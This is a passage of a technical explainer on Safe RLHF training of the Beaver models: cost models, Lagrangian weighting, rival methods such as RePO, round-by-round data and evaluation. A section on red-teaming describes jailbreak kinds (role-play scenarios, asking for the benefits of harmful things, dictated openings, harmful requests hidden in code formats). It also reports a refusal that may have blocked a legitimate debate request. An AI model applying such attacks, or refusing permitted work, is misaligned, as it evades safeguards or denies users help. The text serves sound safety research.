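Adding the labels also raised ranking accuracy by five percentage points. Mixed pairs, which contain one safe and one unsafe answer, may account for most of this gain, because the safety labels settle their ranking. If the ranking-only model was right on 69.5% of mixed pairs, raising that figure to 100% would add 4.7 points overall. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that labels help the model rank two safe answers or two unsafe ones.

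This experiment gives good support for using safety labels to find where harm begins, but it tested only the scoring model. No policy was trained against the ranking-only costs.

In another experiment, Dai and colleagues tested whether the rankings were needed. They trained a policy using the raw output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, an approach based on DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot. GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with Alpaca-7B's, and harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

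Ji and colleagues ran a similar test with 14 classifiers, one for each harm category. They used either the highest or the average probability of harm as the cost. GPT-4 again judged the policies against Alpaca-7B:

| Source of cost | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model with rankings and labels | 82.57% | 85.57% |
| Highest classifier probability | 64.50% | 74.00% |
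| Average classifier probability | 59.07% | 69.43% |

A plausible explanation is that a classifier isn't trained directly on degrees of harm. It can give two clearly unsafe answers a probability of being unsafe close to 1, so the policy has little incentive to move from the worse one to the other. Such differences mattered in round one, when about 44% of comparisons were between two unsafe answers.

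Still, these results support the combined cost model as a whole more strongly than they support rankings in particular. Ji and colleagues replaced one network with 14 and an unbounded score with a probability, so the rankings were not the only difference. Helpfulness also suffered, which suggests that the classifier costs made training work less well overall.

Pandit and colleagues later obtained good results without harm rankings, using a cost model trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. Human judges gave the resulting policy a 59% win rate over Safe RLHF on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness. But they also replaced the adjustable weight on cost with a fixed penalty and built their cost model from a version of Llama 2 already trained for chat. Safety labels alone may therefore be enough with a better starting model or different data, but their comparison does not isolate the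 effect of each difference.

Both experiments by Dai and colleagues concern the first round, when safe and unsafe answers were about equally common. So they don't show how much the rankings or labels contributed in later rounds, when most answers were already safe.

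## How does training weigh helpfulness against cost?

Reinforcement learning needs a single score to maximize, but each answer gets two scores, one from the reward model and one from the cost model. Safe RLHF combines them by subtracting a multiple of the cost from the reward. The multiple changes during training, depending on whether the policy's average cost is over a limit.

### From every answer to the average

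Ideally, the policy would never give a harmful answer. Dai and colleagues express this goal as

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(y,x)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(y,x)\le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and answer } y$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable weights. A language model gives some probability to almost any sequence of tokens, and training samples only a few answers to each prompt, so developers have no practical way to enforce this rule. Dai and colleagues therefore constrained the average instead:

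$$\max_\theta\; J_R \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C\le 0, \qquad J_R=\mathbb{E}\left[R(y,x)\right],\quad J_C=\mathbb{E}\left[C(y,x)\right]+d$$

The margin $d$ sets the limit on average cost at $-d$. Training used $d = 0$ in round one and $d = 3$ afterwards, so Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3 were trained towards an average cost of −3 or lower.

Averaging costs lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a policy that produces one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though half the answers are harmful. A limit of −3 would rule this policy out, but the policy could meet that limit by lowering the first cost to −11 and leaving the harmful answer unchanged. A stricter limit therefore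 gives only indirect control over how often the policy does harm.

### A price on cost

Dai and colleagues solve the constrained problem with a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which acts as a price on cost:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\left[-J_R+\lambda J_C\right]$$

This is equivalent because, for each policy, the inner maximization picks the $\lambda$ that makes the bracket largest. If the policy is over the limit, $J_C$ is positive and the bracket grows without bound as $\lambda$ increases. If the policy is under the limit, the bracket is largest at $\lambda=0$, which leaves $-J_R$. The outer minimization therefore picks the policy with the highest reward among those that are not over the limit.

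Training approaches this solution by alternating between two updates. PPO adjusts the policy to increase $R-\lambda C$ while $\lambda$ stays fixed. Then, with the policy fixed, $\lambda$ rises if average cost is over the limit and falls if it is under.

Suppose a detailed crime plan has a reward of 5 and a cost of 4, and a refusal has a reward of 2 and a cost of −3. Each response's score is its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. At $\lambda=0.2$, the plan scores 4.2 and the refusal 2.6, so training favours the plan. At $\lambda=1$, the plan scores 1 and the refusal 5. The scores are equal at $\lambda=3/7$, or about 0.43, and training favours the refusal above that value.

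### How fast the multiplier moves

Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of $\lambda$:

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,J_C$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learning rate, and a moving average of recent costs estimates $J_C$. The extra $\lambda$ on the right appears because the slope of $\lambda J_C$ with respect to $\ln\lambda$ is $\lambda J_C$. Using the logarithm also keeps $\lambda$ positive.

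The same average cost can move $\lambda$ in opposite directions in different rounds. Take an average cost of −1 and each round's starting settings:

| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Starting $\lambda$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| $d$ | 0 | 3 |
| $J_C$ | −1 | 2 |
| Change in $\ln\lambda$ | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| New $\lambda$ | 0.990 | 0.520 |

Training slightly lowers the weight on cost in round one because the policy is already safe enough. In round two, the policy's cost is two points over the stricter limit, so training raises the weight.

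A more common rule adds a multiple of the violation directly to $\lambda$ and keeps $\lambda$ from falling below zero, as in *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to the OmniSafe library for safe reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues' rule changes $\lambda$ by roughly $\alpha\lambda^2J_C$, so the same violation changes a large $\lambda$ much more than a small one. With $\alpha=0.04$ and a policy two points over the limit, one update adds about 0.35 to a $\lambda$ of 2 but only 0.0008 to a $\lambda$ of 0.1.

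This also makes $\lambda$ climb faster than it falls. With the round-one settings, a policy that stayed one point under the limit would take about 100 updates to halve $\lambda$. A policy that stayed one point over the limit would double $\lambda$ in about 50 updates and push it past 10 in just over 90. A real policy would respond to the rising $\lambda$ long before then, but $\lambda$ can be slow to rise when harmful responses return after a long safe period.

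### Scaling, the KL penalty and a suspect formula

A large $\lambda$ could make the policy updates too big, so Dai and colleagues divide the combined objective by $1+\lambda$. This gives reward a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and cost a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which always add up to one. The weights are equal at $\lambda=1$, and cost has 80% of the weight at $\lambda=4$.

The KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the reference model, enters both scores. In the conference paper, Dai and colleagues subtract it from the reward with strength $\beta$ and add it to the cost with the same strength. Write $k$ for the log-ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. The scaled objective is then

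$$\frac{(R-\beta k)-\lambda(C+\beta k)}{1+\lambda}=\frac{R-\lambda C}{1+\lambda}-\beta k$$

The penalty's strength stays at $\beta$ whatever the value of $\lambda$. In the preprint, Dai and colleagues instead used $\beta/2$ in each score, explaining that they split the penalty evenly because of the later division by $1+\lambda$. With that split, the same calculation gives a total strength of $\beta/2$. Both versions list $\beta=0.1$, so anyone reproducing the models from the papers has to choose between an effective penalty of 0.1 and 0.05.

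During reinforcement learning, a separate loss also trains the policy on Stanford's Alpaca instruction data to preserve its general abilities. Dai and colleagues used this data because they had no access to LLaMA's pretraining text, which the loss would ordinarily use. The loss has its own weight and is not divided by $1+\lambda$.

The printed formula for the cost update appears to contain a mistake. PPO multiplies each token's advantage, which measures how much better or worse the token turned out than expected, by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. To keep steps small, it takes the lower of this product and the same product with the ratio clipped to between 0.9 and 1.1. The lower value is the cautious choice when the aim is to raise a score. For cost, the aim is to lower it, so the higher value is the cautious choice, but Dai and colleagues print the lower one here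 too.

A token with a cost advantage of 2 made the answer more harmful than expected. If the token's probability has risen by 30%, the unclipped value is 2.6 and the clipped value is 2.2. The printed formula selects 2.2, which is constant, so nothing pushes the probability back down. If the probability has instead fallen by 30%, the formula selects the unclipped value, 1.4, and keeps pushing the probability down beyond the range that PPO's clipping is meant to enforce.

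The training code may well have used a correct version of the formula. OmniSafe's *The Lagrange Algorithms*, which documents a library by several of the same researchers, combines the two advantages into $(A_R-\lambda A_C)/(1+\lambda)$. PPO can then maximise this single quantity, and its usual clipping is correct. Peng and colleagues print the same doubtful form as Dai and colleagues, so the released training code is a better guide than either paper. Even the printed form would do little harm while the ratio of new to old probabilities stays between 0.9 and 1.1.

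### Fixed weights and a single preference

Dai and colleagues tested the adjustable weight against the simpler method of fixing it in advance. Using the round-one models, they trained policies on

$$R_\nu(y,x)=R(y,x)-\nu\,C(y,x)$$

with $\nu$ set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers with Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and harmlessness. Weights of 0.5 and below, or 5 and above, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but still fell short of Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues published these win rates only as a plot, without exact figures.

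In theory, a fixed weight should be able to match an adjustable one. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show that for a given $\lambda$ the ideal policy is

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y,x)-\lambda C(y,x)}{\beta}\right)$$

If training settles at some value $\lambda^*$, then training with the weight fixed at $\lambda^*$ from the start has the same ideal solution. The advantage of adjusting the weight would be avoiding a search for this value. Perhaps the best fixed weight lay between the ones tested, or perhaps changing the weight during training helped PPO reach a better policy.

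The KL penalty could also explain part of the difference. The fixed-weight formula doesn't divide by $1+\nu$, so at $\nu=100$ the combined score is about 100 times as large relative to the penalty as in Safe RLHF. If Dai and colleagues trained with the formula as printed, the penalty did much less to keep the high-weight policies from drifting and over-optimizing. At $\nu=1$ the scale differs only by a factor of two, so the comparison with moderate weights is more informative. They chose among saved versions of the policy in the same way for every method, which makes the comparison fairer.

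Dai and colleagues also trained another baseline without separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores. They trained one reward model on crowdworkers' overall preferences between the round-one answers, then ran ordinary PPO. GPT-4 judged the resulting model clearly more helpful than Alpaca-7B, but its gain in harmlessness was much smaller than Safe RLHF's. This supports separating the two qualities, although the labels, scoring models and training objective all changed together. The fixed-weight runs isolate the effect of the adjustable multiplier better because they kept the separate reward and cost models.

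### When safe answers pay for harmful ones

Very safe answers can offset harmful ones in the average cost, which Peng and colleagues call "safety compensation". Under Safe RLHF, lowering one answer's cost from −10 to −11 improves the training objective as much as lowering another's from 1 to 0, although only the second change turns a harmful answer into a safe one. Once the average cost is under the limit, $\lambda$ also falls, which reduces the penalty on the remaining harmful answers.

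Their remedy, rectified policy optimization (RePO), counts only cost above zero:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\left[-J_R+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{C(y,x),0\}\big]\right]$$

with the usual KL penalty added. The average of $\max\{C,0\}$ is zero only if no answer has a positive cost, so this restores the ideal constraint. In each training batch, safe answers affect the policy only through their reward, while unsafe ones are scored on reward and cost together. The penalty $\lambda$ can rise but never fall, although Peng and colleagues cap it in practice.

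The first experiments used sets of prompts chosen by Alpaca-7B's average cost. In one set, the average was already under the limit, but nearly half of the answers were unsafe. Training with the constraint on average cost did not make the answers to these prompts any safer, whereas RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. Towards the end of training, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 could still be unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO. The runs were repeated with five random seeds, so this is good evidence that safe answers offset unsafe ones in the average in practice.

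Peng and colleagues also compared fully trained policies. The cost figures below come from the round-one cost model, while GPT-4o judged safety on a different set of prompts.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Cost of zero or less | Safe according to GPT-4o | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
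| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

The first row describes the released Beaver-v1. Its average cost was far below the round-one limit of zero, but more than 9% of its answers had positive costs.

RePO did better on every measure, but counting only positive costs explains less of the difference than the table suggests. Beaver-v1 came from a separate training run with different settings. For Llama 3.2 3B, Peng and colleagues trained both policies themselves, but gave RePO a learning rate 2.5 times as high. They also multiplied RePO's reward objective by 0.05, but not its cost objective, and list no such change for Safe RLHF. Shrinking the reward could have made the policy safer by itself. It also makes RePO's higher average reward more impressive, since training put less direct weight on reward.

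### A multiplier that keeps moving

The multiplier $\lambda$ can also rise and fall in cycles during training. High costs push $\lambda$ up, which makes the policy more cautious. Costs then fall, $\lambda$ comes down, and the policy can become more harmful again. Pandit and colleagues argue that theory guarantees safety only for an average over the policies produced during training, and that averaging the weights of a large language model is not practical. Developers release a single policy, which may come from any point in the cycle. Dai and colleagues could reduce this risk by checking several saved versions before choosing one.

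The method adjusts the weight automatically but still needs tuning. According to OmniSafe, a high starting value or learning rate for $\lambda$ can lead to low reward, while low values can let the policy break the constraint. Dai and colleagues changed the starting value in both later rounds and raised the learning rate in round two. Safe RLHF therefore requires choosing a limit and two settings that control how training approaches it, instead of a single weight. The limit is easier to interpret than a weight, though, because it refers to the cost model's scale.

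Pandit and colleagues' alternative, Certifiable Safe RLHF, fixes $\lambda$ and switches the penalty off whenever average cost is under the limit:

$$\max_\theta\; J_R-\lambda\max\{J_C,0\}$$

Pandit and colleagues average the costs of all answers before replacing a negative result with zero, so a very safe answer can offset a harmful one. RePO prevents this by replacing each answer's negative cost with zero before averaging. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety only on average, but argue that a limit on every answer would make training brittle by focusing it on the worst violation.

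Their guarantee concerns the best possible policy under this objective. If every reward lies between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, they state that a weight of at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$ keeps average cost within $\varepsilon$ of the limit, with at least as much reward as the best policy that obeys the limit exactly. If rewards can be negative, the weight needs to be twice as large, because breaking the limit could raise the average reward by as much as $2R_{\max}$, and the penalty $\lambda\varepsilon$ must be at least that big to rule out violations larger than $\varepsilon$. In practice, Pandit and colleagues used a moderate weight chosen by experiment, and PPO may not find the best policy.

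Human judges preferred the resulting policy to Safe RLHF in a modest majority of comparisons. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safety training, 106 of its answers were safe, compared with 22 from Safe RLHF. However, Pandit and colleagues judged the jailbreak answers with their own cost model, which had also helped train their policy. Neither result isolates the effect of the fixed penalty, because the cost model changed too.

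### Confidence and whole distributions

HC-RLHF (Chittepu et al., 2025) also keeps a constraint, but replaces the limit on expected cost with a high-confidence guarantee of safety. It uses the Seldonian framework, an approach to machine learning in which a constraint has to hold with a chosen probability.

A confidence requirement is useful because developers can only estimate average cost from a sample. Suppose 100 answers have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 6. The estimate meets a limit of zero, but its standard error is 0.6, so a one-sided 95% upper bound on the true average is about 0.5. Bringing that bound down to zero would take roughly 390 answers with the same average and spread. A confidence requirement protects against a lucky sample, but it can't correct a cost model that scores harmful answers as safe.

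RAD (2026) constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average. Chittepu and colleagues call this requirement distributional dominance. In its simplest form, the policy's costs may not exceed any given level more often than costs in a reference distribution do. RAD imposes the requirement using optimal transport, a method for comparing distributions by how much one must be moved to match the other.

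In Peng and colleagues' example, a policy with costs of −10 and 5 has a lower average cost than a reference with costs of −3 and 1. But the policy fails the dominance test, because half of its answers have costs above 1 and none of the reference's do. The protection this test gives depends on the reference, since a policy can dominate a harmful reference and still be harmful.

### The case for an average

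The average constraint has useful mathematical properties that a limit on every answer lacks. Average cost is linear in the policy's probabilities. If at least one policy is strictly under the limit, a condition named after the mathematician Morton Slater, the constrained problem and its min-max version with the order of optimization reversed have the same optimal value. Chittepu and colleagues use this result, known as strong duality, to reduce the search for the best policy to a search for one number, $\lambda$. For the ideal policy at each value of $\lambda$, they show that

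$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\left[C\right]=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\operatorname{Var}(C\mid x)\right]\le 0$$

Raising $\lambda$, the weight on cost, therefore never raises the ideal policy's average cost, and it has the most effect when a prompt's possible answers differ widely in harm. This justifies raising $\lambda$ when the policy is over the cost limit. The result is not guaranteed to hold for the Beaver runs, because Dai and colleagues also divided the objective by $1+\lambda$ and PPO only approximates the ideal policy.

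A strict limit usually fails Slater's condition. The average of $\max\{C,0\}$ can't be negative, so no policy can be strictly below a limit of zero, as the condition requires. Peng and colleagues give this as one reason for using a penalty that only rises instead of an ordinary Lagrange multiplier.

Cost models sometimes score safe answers as unsafe, which is a practical reason not to make the limit too strict. Under a strict limit, every such error would train the policy to avoid an acceptable answer. A limit on average cost can allow for some of these errors, but it can also allow some harmful answers. RePO's gains in average reward suggest that a strict limit need not make a policy less helpful, at least as measured by the learned reward.

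## What changed from one round to the next?

Crowdworkers labelled answers from Alpaca-7B in round one, from Beaver-v1 in round two and from Beaver-v2 in round three. There was no fourth round, so none of the scoring models learned from Beaver-v3's answers.

The rounds were not exact repetitions with fresh answers. The team also changed the mixture of prompts and ten of the training settings.

### The prompts

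At the start of each round, Dai and colleagues adjusted the balance between four types of prompt:

| Type of prompt | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to safety | 1,448 | 1,480 | 1,501 |
| Safety-related, solved | 379 | 1,449 | 2,471 |
| Safety-related, unsolved | 3,491 | 1,500 | 942 |
| Red-team | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Total | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |

Round one used only public prompts, about two-thirds of which were unsolved safety prompts. For round two, the researchers added 464 prompts from attacks on Beaver-v1, which made up 9.5% of the set. Round three included 636 red-team prompts, or 11.5% of the set. The paper doesn't specify whether the 636 include any of the earlier 464, so the researchers may have collected anywhere from 636 to 1,100 in total.

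Neither version of the paper defines "solved". It most naturally means that the latest model answers the prompt safely, in which case Alpaca-7B could already answer the 379 solved prompts in round one safely. The crowdworkers' labels are consistent with this reading. Unsolved and red-team prompts made up 66%, 40% and 28% of the three sets, and crowdworkers labelled at least one answer unsafe in a somewhat lower share of answer pairs, at 59%, 38% and 17%. It is unclear whether one unsafe answer out of several was enough to make a prompt unsolved.

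The falling number of unsolved prompts is an imperfect measure of progress because the set of public safety prompts changed between rounds. The total of solved and unsolved prompts fell from 3,870 to 2,949 and then rose to 3,413, so the researchers must have removed some prompts and later added others.

The researchers had begun red-teaming to keep the mix of prompts balanced, but this only partly worked. The combined share of unsolved and red-team prompts still fell by more than half between rounds one and three.

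In each round, the team collected answers to a set of prompts for labelling, then trained the policy on the same prompts with reinforcement learning. This probably made the cost model's scores more reliable during training, since the cost model had learned from answers to those prompts. But it also meant that reinforcement learning could correct harmful behaviour only if some prompt in the set brought it out.

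### Attacking the latest model

Red-teaming is one reason the three rounds had to happen in sequence. Dai and colleagues later trained unified reward and cost models on data from all three rounds. They say they didn't use these models to train a policy in a single round because they needed to attack the intermediate policies to get new prompts for the next round.

Dai and colleagues kept prompts that exposed weaknesses the original data didn't cover. They sort the successful attacks into four kinds but don't say how common each was.

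Dai and colleagues call the first kind partial harmfulness. The model refuses a request but gives harmful details while explaining why, or it gives the details and then condemns them. They see this as an intermediate stage in making a model both more helpful and less harmful. The reward and cost models may have encouraged it, since harmful details can raise an answer's reward while the words of a refusal lower its cost. Alpaca-7B would have been a poor model to test for this problem, which appears once a model has partly learned to refuse.

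Scenario assumptions are attacks that use role-play or an imagined situation. A user might ask the model to argue as someone with hateful beliefs would, and Beaver-v1 sometimes did so.

Contradictory analysis is an attack in which the user asks for the benefits of something harmful. A model may correctly answer that a policy is a bad idea when asked directly, but still list its advantages when told to explain them. The published example succeeded against Beaver-v2, so two rounds of training had not removed the weakness.

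The last kind is complex text command embedding. The user dictates the answer's opening words, or hides a harmful instruction among several others. Changing the format can also elicit a harmful answer. In one example, Beaver-v1 wrote a computer program expressing a racist judgement that it would not make when asked directly.

Dai and colleagues attribute every kind of attack except partial harmfulness to language models' tendency to follow instructions. The reward model had learned to score that tendency as helpful, so these attacks exploit the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that Safe RLHF was supposed to manage.

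The paper prints five successful attacks alongside Beaver-v3's responses to the same prompts, all of which are refusals. This is weak evidence of general resistance, because the researchers chose the examples and Beaver-v3 may have trained on those prompts. One refusal also suggests that the model may have become less helpful with legitimate requests. The contradictory-analysis prompt asks for arguments in favour of an unjust policy, and Beaver-v3 declines to give any, though a student preparing for a debate might want them too.

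The researchers' collection was far smaller than the set of 38,961 attacks that Ganguli and colleagues released. But it had the advantage of coming entirely from attacks on the model the team was about to retrain, whereas the public attacks had targeted Anthropic's models.

### Several answers to each prompt

Crowdworkers needed several different answers to compare, so Dai and colleagues sampled three to six per prompt, using temperatures of 0.001, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.2. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. At temperature $T$, a token with probability $p$ gets a new probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the more likely one rises to 69% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 58% at 1.2. At 0.001, the model picks it practically every time.

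Two further limits kept very unlikely tokens out of the answers. The model sampled each token only from the 50 most likely, and only from the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability reached 95%.

The three rounds averaged 5.9, 6.2 and 6.0 pairs of answers per prompt. Four answers make six pairs, so four answers per prompt must have been typical. This would fit a plan of one answer at each temperature, though Dai and colleagues don't describe it that way. They let crowdworkers mark pairs as invalid, which may account for some of the variation.

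During reinforcement learning, the policy produced two answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1.2, without the 95% limit and with an added penalty for repeating tokens. The cost model therefore had to score answers that were more erratic than most of those it was trained on. These settings were the same in all three rounds, so collecting answers from the latest policy did not remove this mismatch.

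### Unsafe answers become scarce

As the policy improved and the prompts changed, the labelled data looked very different from round to round:

| Pairs of answers | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-safe | 12,811 | 18,786 | 27,639 |
| Mixed | 4,837 | 5,398 | 3,688 |
| Dual-unsafe | 13,687 | 6,339 | 1,973 |
| Total | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| Unsafe share of answers | 51% | 30% | 11% |

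The last row counts an answer each time it appears in a pair. A dual-unsafe pair contributes two unsafe answers and a mixed pair contributes one, so the round-one share is

$$\frac{2\times 13{,}687+4{,}837}{2\times 31{,}335}\approx 51\%$$

The shares are for Alpaca-7B, Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2, because the answers in each round came from the model that the round started with. Each model answered a different set of prompts, so the shares are not a fair comparison of the models' safety.

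If each prompt had about four answers, each answer appears in three pairs, and the data contains roughly 10,700 distinct unsafe answers from round one, 6,000 from round two and 2,500 from round three. The cost model learns to recognise harm from these examples, and by the third round it had about a quarter as many as in the first.

Dual-unsafe pairs became even scarcer, falling by 86%. They are the only pairs in which crowdworkers ranked one unsafe answer against another, so they provide most of the information about degrees of harm. The round-three cost model was trained on fewer than 2,000 of them. If the policy began giving seriously harmful answers again during training, the cost model might classify them as unsafe but score their severity inaccurately.

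Later rounds contained fewer unsafe answers, but an unsafe answer was more likely to be paired with a safe answer to the same prompt. Such mixed pairs made up 15% of an unsafe answer's pairings in round one, 30% in round two and 48% in round three. When nearly every answer to a dangerous question is unsafe, a cost model can do well by using only the question. In a mixed pair the question is the same on both sides, so the model has to use the answers to tell them apart.

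The imbalance also affects how to read accuracy figures, since a classifier that labelled every answer safe would have been right for 49% of answers in round one and 89% in round three.

### What "retrained" means

Dai and colleagues built their reward and cost models from LLaMA-7B and mention no exception for the later rounds. This suggests that they trained a new cost model from LLaMA-7B each round instead of continuing to train the previous one on new data.

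PKU-Alignment released a separate cost model for each round, including *beaver-7b-v2.0-cost* for round two. It names both LLaMA and Alpaca as starting points in its documentation for the round-one, round-three and unified models. The repeated wording looks like a template, so it is weaker evidence of the starting point than the paper's specific account. Neither the documentation nor the paper mentions starting from an earlier round's cost model.

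Dai and colleagues probably trained each cost model only on its own round's data, although they never say so directly. They contrast the models from each round with the unified models, which they describe as trained on balanced data from all three rounds. If the round-three models had already used all the data, there would have been less reason to train unified ones.

The released documentation does not specify which round's data trained each model. PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Reward Model*, which covers the round-two reward model, lists the training data as PKU-SafeRLHF without naming a round. The cost models' documentation does the same. The dataset now available under that name is the later collection from Ji and colleagues, so it is not a record of the data used to train any of these models.

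Using only the newest data would depart from Anthropic's practice, since Bai and colleagues mixed new comparisons with old ones. Pooling all the Beaver data would have kept the unsafe share at about 30% in round three, instead of 11%, and given the cost model more than 20,000 dual-unsafe pairs. But many of those examples would have been blatant failures by Alpaca-7B that Beaver-v2 no longer produced. Training on only the newest answers can focus the cost model on mistakes the current policy still makes.

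Starting again also means that the cost models have no common scale, so the same cost can mean different things in different rounds. PKU-Alignment's example of an assistant answering "hello" shows this. The unified cost model scored the exchange −7.66, the round-one model gives it −10.75, and PKU-Alignment shows a score of +0.40 from the round-three model, just on the unsafe side. One greeting is weak evidence of the models' overall accuracy, especially since they were trained mainly on much longer answers to much harder prompts.

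Each round's reinforcement learning started from the previous round's policy, so Beaver-v3 is Alpaca-7B after three successive rounds of training.

Dai and colleagues say they combined human checks with a unified scoring model to decide which saved version of the policy to carry forward. The finished unified models needed data from all three rounds, so the researchers could not have used them to choose Beaver-v1, whose answers they collected in round two. They may have used an interim model trained on the data available at the time.

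### The settings that moved

Most of the settings for reinforcement learning stayed the same, including the policy's peak learning rate, the strength of the KL penalty and the width of PPO's clipping band. These ones changed:

| Setting | Round one | Round two | Round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate for λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
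| Weight on Alpaca instruction data | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Passes through the prompts | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Batches combined in each update | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Weight decay for the policy | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Learning-rate schedule for the policy | Cosine | Constant | Constant |
| Learning-rate schedule for the critics | Cosine | Constant | Constant |
| Regularization of reward and cost models | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

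The critics are networks that estimate expected reward and cost for PPO. Weight decay pulls a network's weights slightly towards zero. A cosine schedule gradually lowers the learning rate to near zero, so it averages about half its peak over a full run. Switching to a constant rate roughly doubled the average size of the policy's updates, but combining eight batches instead of four halved the number of updates, so these two changes nearly cancel. The extra pass through the prompts in round three gave the policy about a third more training.

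The stricter limit on cost is the most important change for safety. In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues describe its margin as a way "to overshoot the constraint". Some answers can be harmful even when the average cost is low, so aiming for −3 leaves some room for error. They don't explain why they chose −3 or why they introduced the stricter limit in round two.

The new limit interacts with the regularization that the team introduced in the same round. In round one, nothing in the loss stopped the cost model from giving a clearly safe answer an ever lower score. Regularization penalizes large scores, so it creates a point where pushing further no longer pays. For a safe answer, considering only the safety label and the regularization, that point is where

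$$\sigma(C)=-0.01\,C, \quad\text{so}\quad C\approx-3.4$$

The harm ranking moves scores away from this value. If both answers in a pair are labelled safe and the cost model can predict the labels and the ranking perfectly, the loss is lowest when the safer answer scores about −5.4 and the other about −2.5, an average of roughly −4.

A limit of −3 is therefore quite strict on this scale. A policy that gave only safe answers would score only about one point below it, so it would have little room to offset harmful answers with extremely safe ones. The same limit would have been much easier to meet on the unregularized scale of round one, where a greeting could score −10.75. These figures assume that training reached the lowest possible loss. Two passes through the data probably didn't achieve that, so the actual scores could have been more spread out or closer to zero.

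The changes to λ also made the weight on cost respond faster in the later rounds. Round two began with half as much weight on cost as the other rounds, which gave helpfulness more influence until λ had time to rise.

### A reference model that moves too

Because the team renewed the reference model for the KL penalty every round, the reference in round three should have been Beaver-v2.

Write $\pi_0$ for Alpaca-7B and $\pi_1$, $\pi_2$ and $\pi_3$ for the Beaver models. For any answer, the change over the whole project splits into one part per round:

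$$\log\frac{\pi_3}{\pi_0}=\log\frac{\pi_3}{\pi_2}+\log\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1}+\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}$$

In round three, the penalty applies only to the $\pi_3/\pi_2$ term. The others are already fixed, and the policy pays nothing for them.

Suppose an answer becomes ten times as likely in each round. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the penalty lowers its score by $0.1\times\ln 10$, or about 0.23 points, each round. After three rounds, the answer is a thousand times as likely as it was under Alpaca-7B. If Alpaca-7B had remained the reference, the penalty would have grown to 0.46 in round two and 0.69 in round three.

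Resetting the reference makes sense because Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers about half the time on the round-one prompts, and a permanent penalty for moving away from it would have pulled the later models back towards behaviour the team was trying to remove. Fresh labels also make further movement safer, because the new scoring models have learned from answers close to the current policy's. The risk is that small errors in each round's scores can add up in the same direction. For instance, if all three reward models slightly overrate confident answers, the policy can become a little more overconfident each round without ever moving far from its latest reference.

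Continued training on the Alpaca instruction data during reinforcement learning was the other constraint keeping the policy close to the starting model. The team weakened this constraint too, lowering its weight from 8 in round one to 2 in round two and 1 in round three. As a result, the learned scores had much more influence over Beaver-v3 than over Beaver-v1.

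## How much safer and more helpful did the model become?

On Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts, crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. In side-by-side comparisons, people and GPT-4 preferred Beaver-v3 for helpfulness and harmlessness. Later tests by other researchers confirm that Beaver-v3 gives few harmful answers to dangerous prompts from other collections. These tests give much less support for the gain in helpfulness, which the team measured largely on prompts where a good answer was often a refusal.

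### The evaluation set

Dai and colleagues built their own test set because they found no existing one that covered both helpfulness and safety. It combines prompts written for the 14 harm categories, public prompts kept out of training, and 10% of the prompts from each round of red-teaming. They don't give its size. Judging by the number of red-team prompts in the training sets, the red-teaming portion probably contained between 60 and 120 prompts.

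Testing on the red-team prompts favours Beaver-v3 over the two earlier models. The researchers kept these prompts because they had defeated Beaver-v1 or Beaver-v2, and they did not run a fourth round to find prompts that defeated Beaver-v3. Dai and colleagues may also have trained Beaver-v3 on some of the red-team prompts, since they mention excluding only the public prompts from training.

Every test consisted of a single question and answer, and the published examples are all in English. The results therefore provide little evidence about attacks that develop over several turns, or about other languages.

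### Fewer harmful answers

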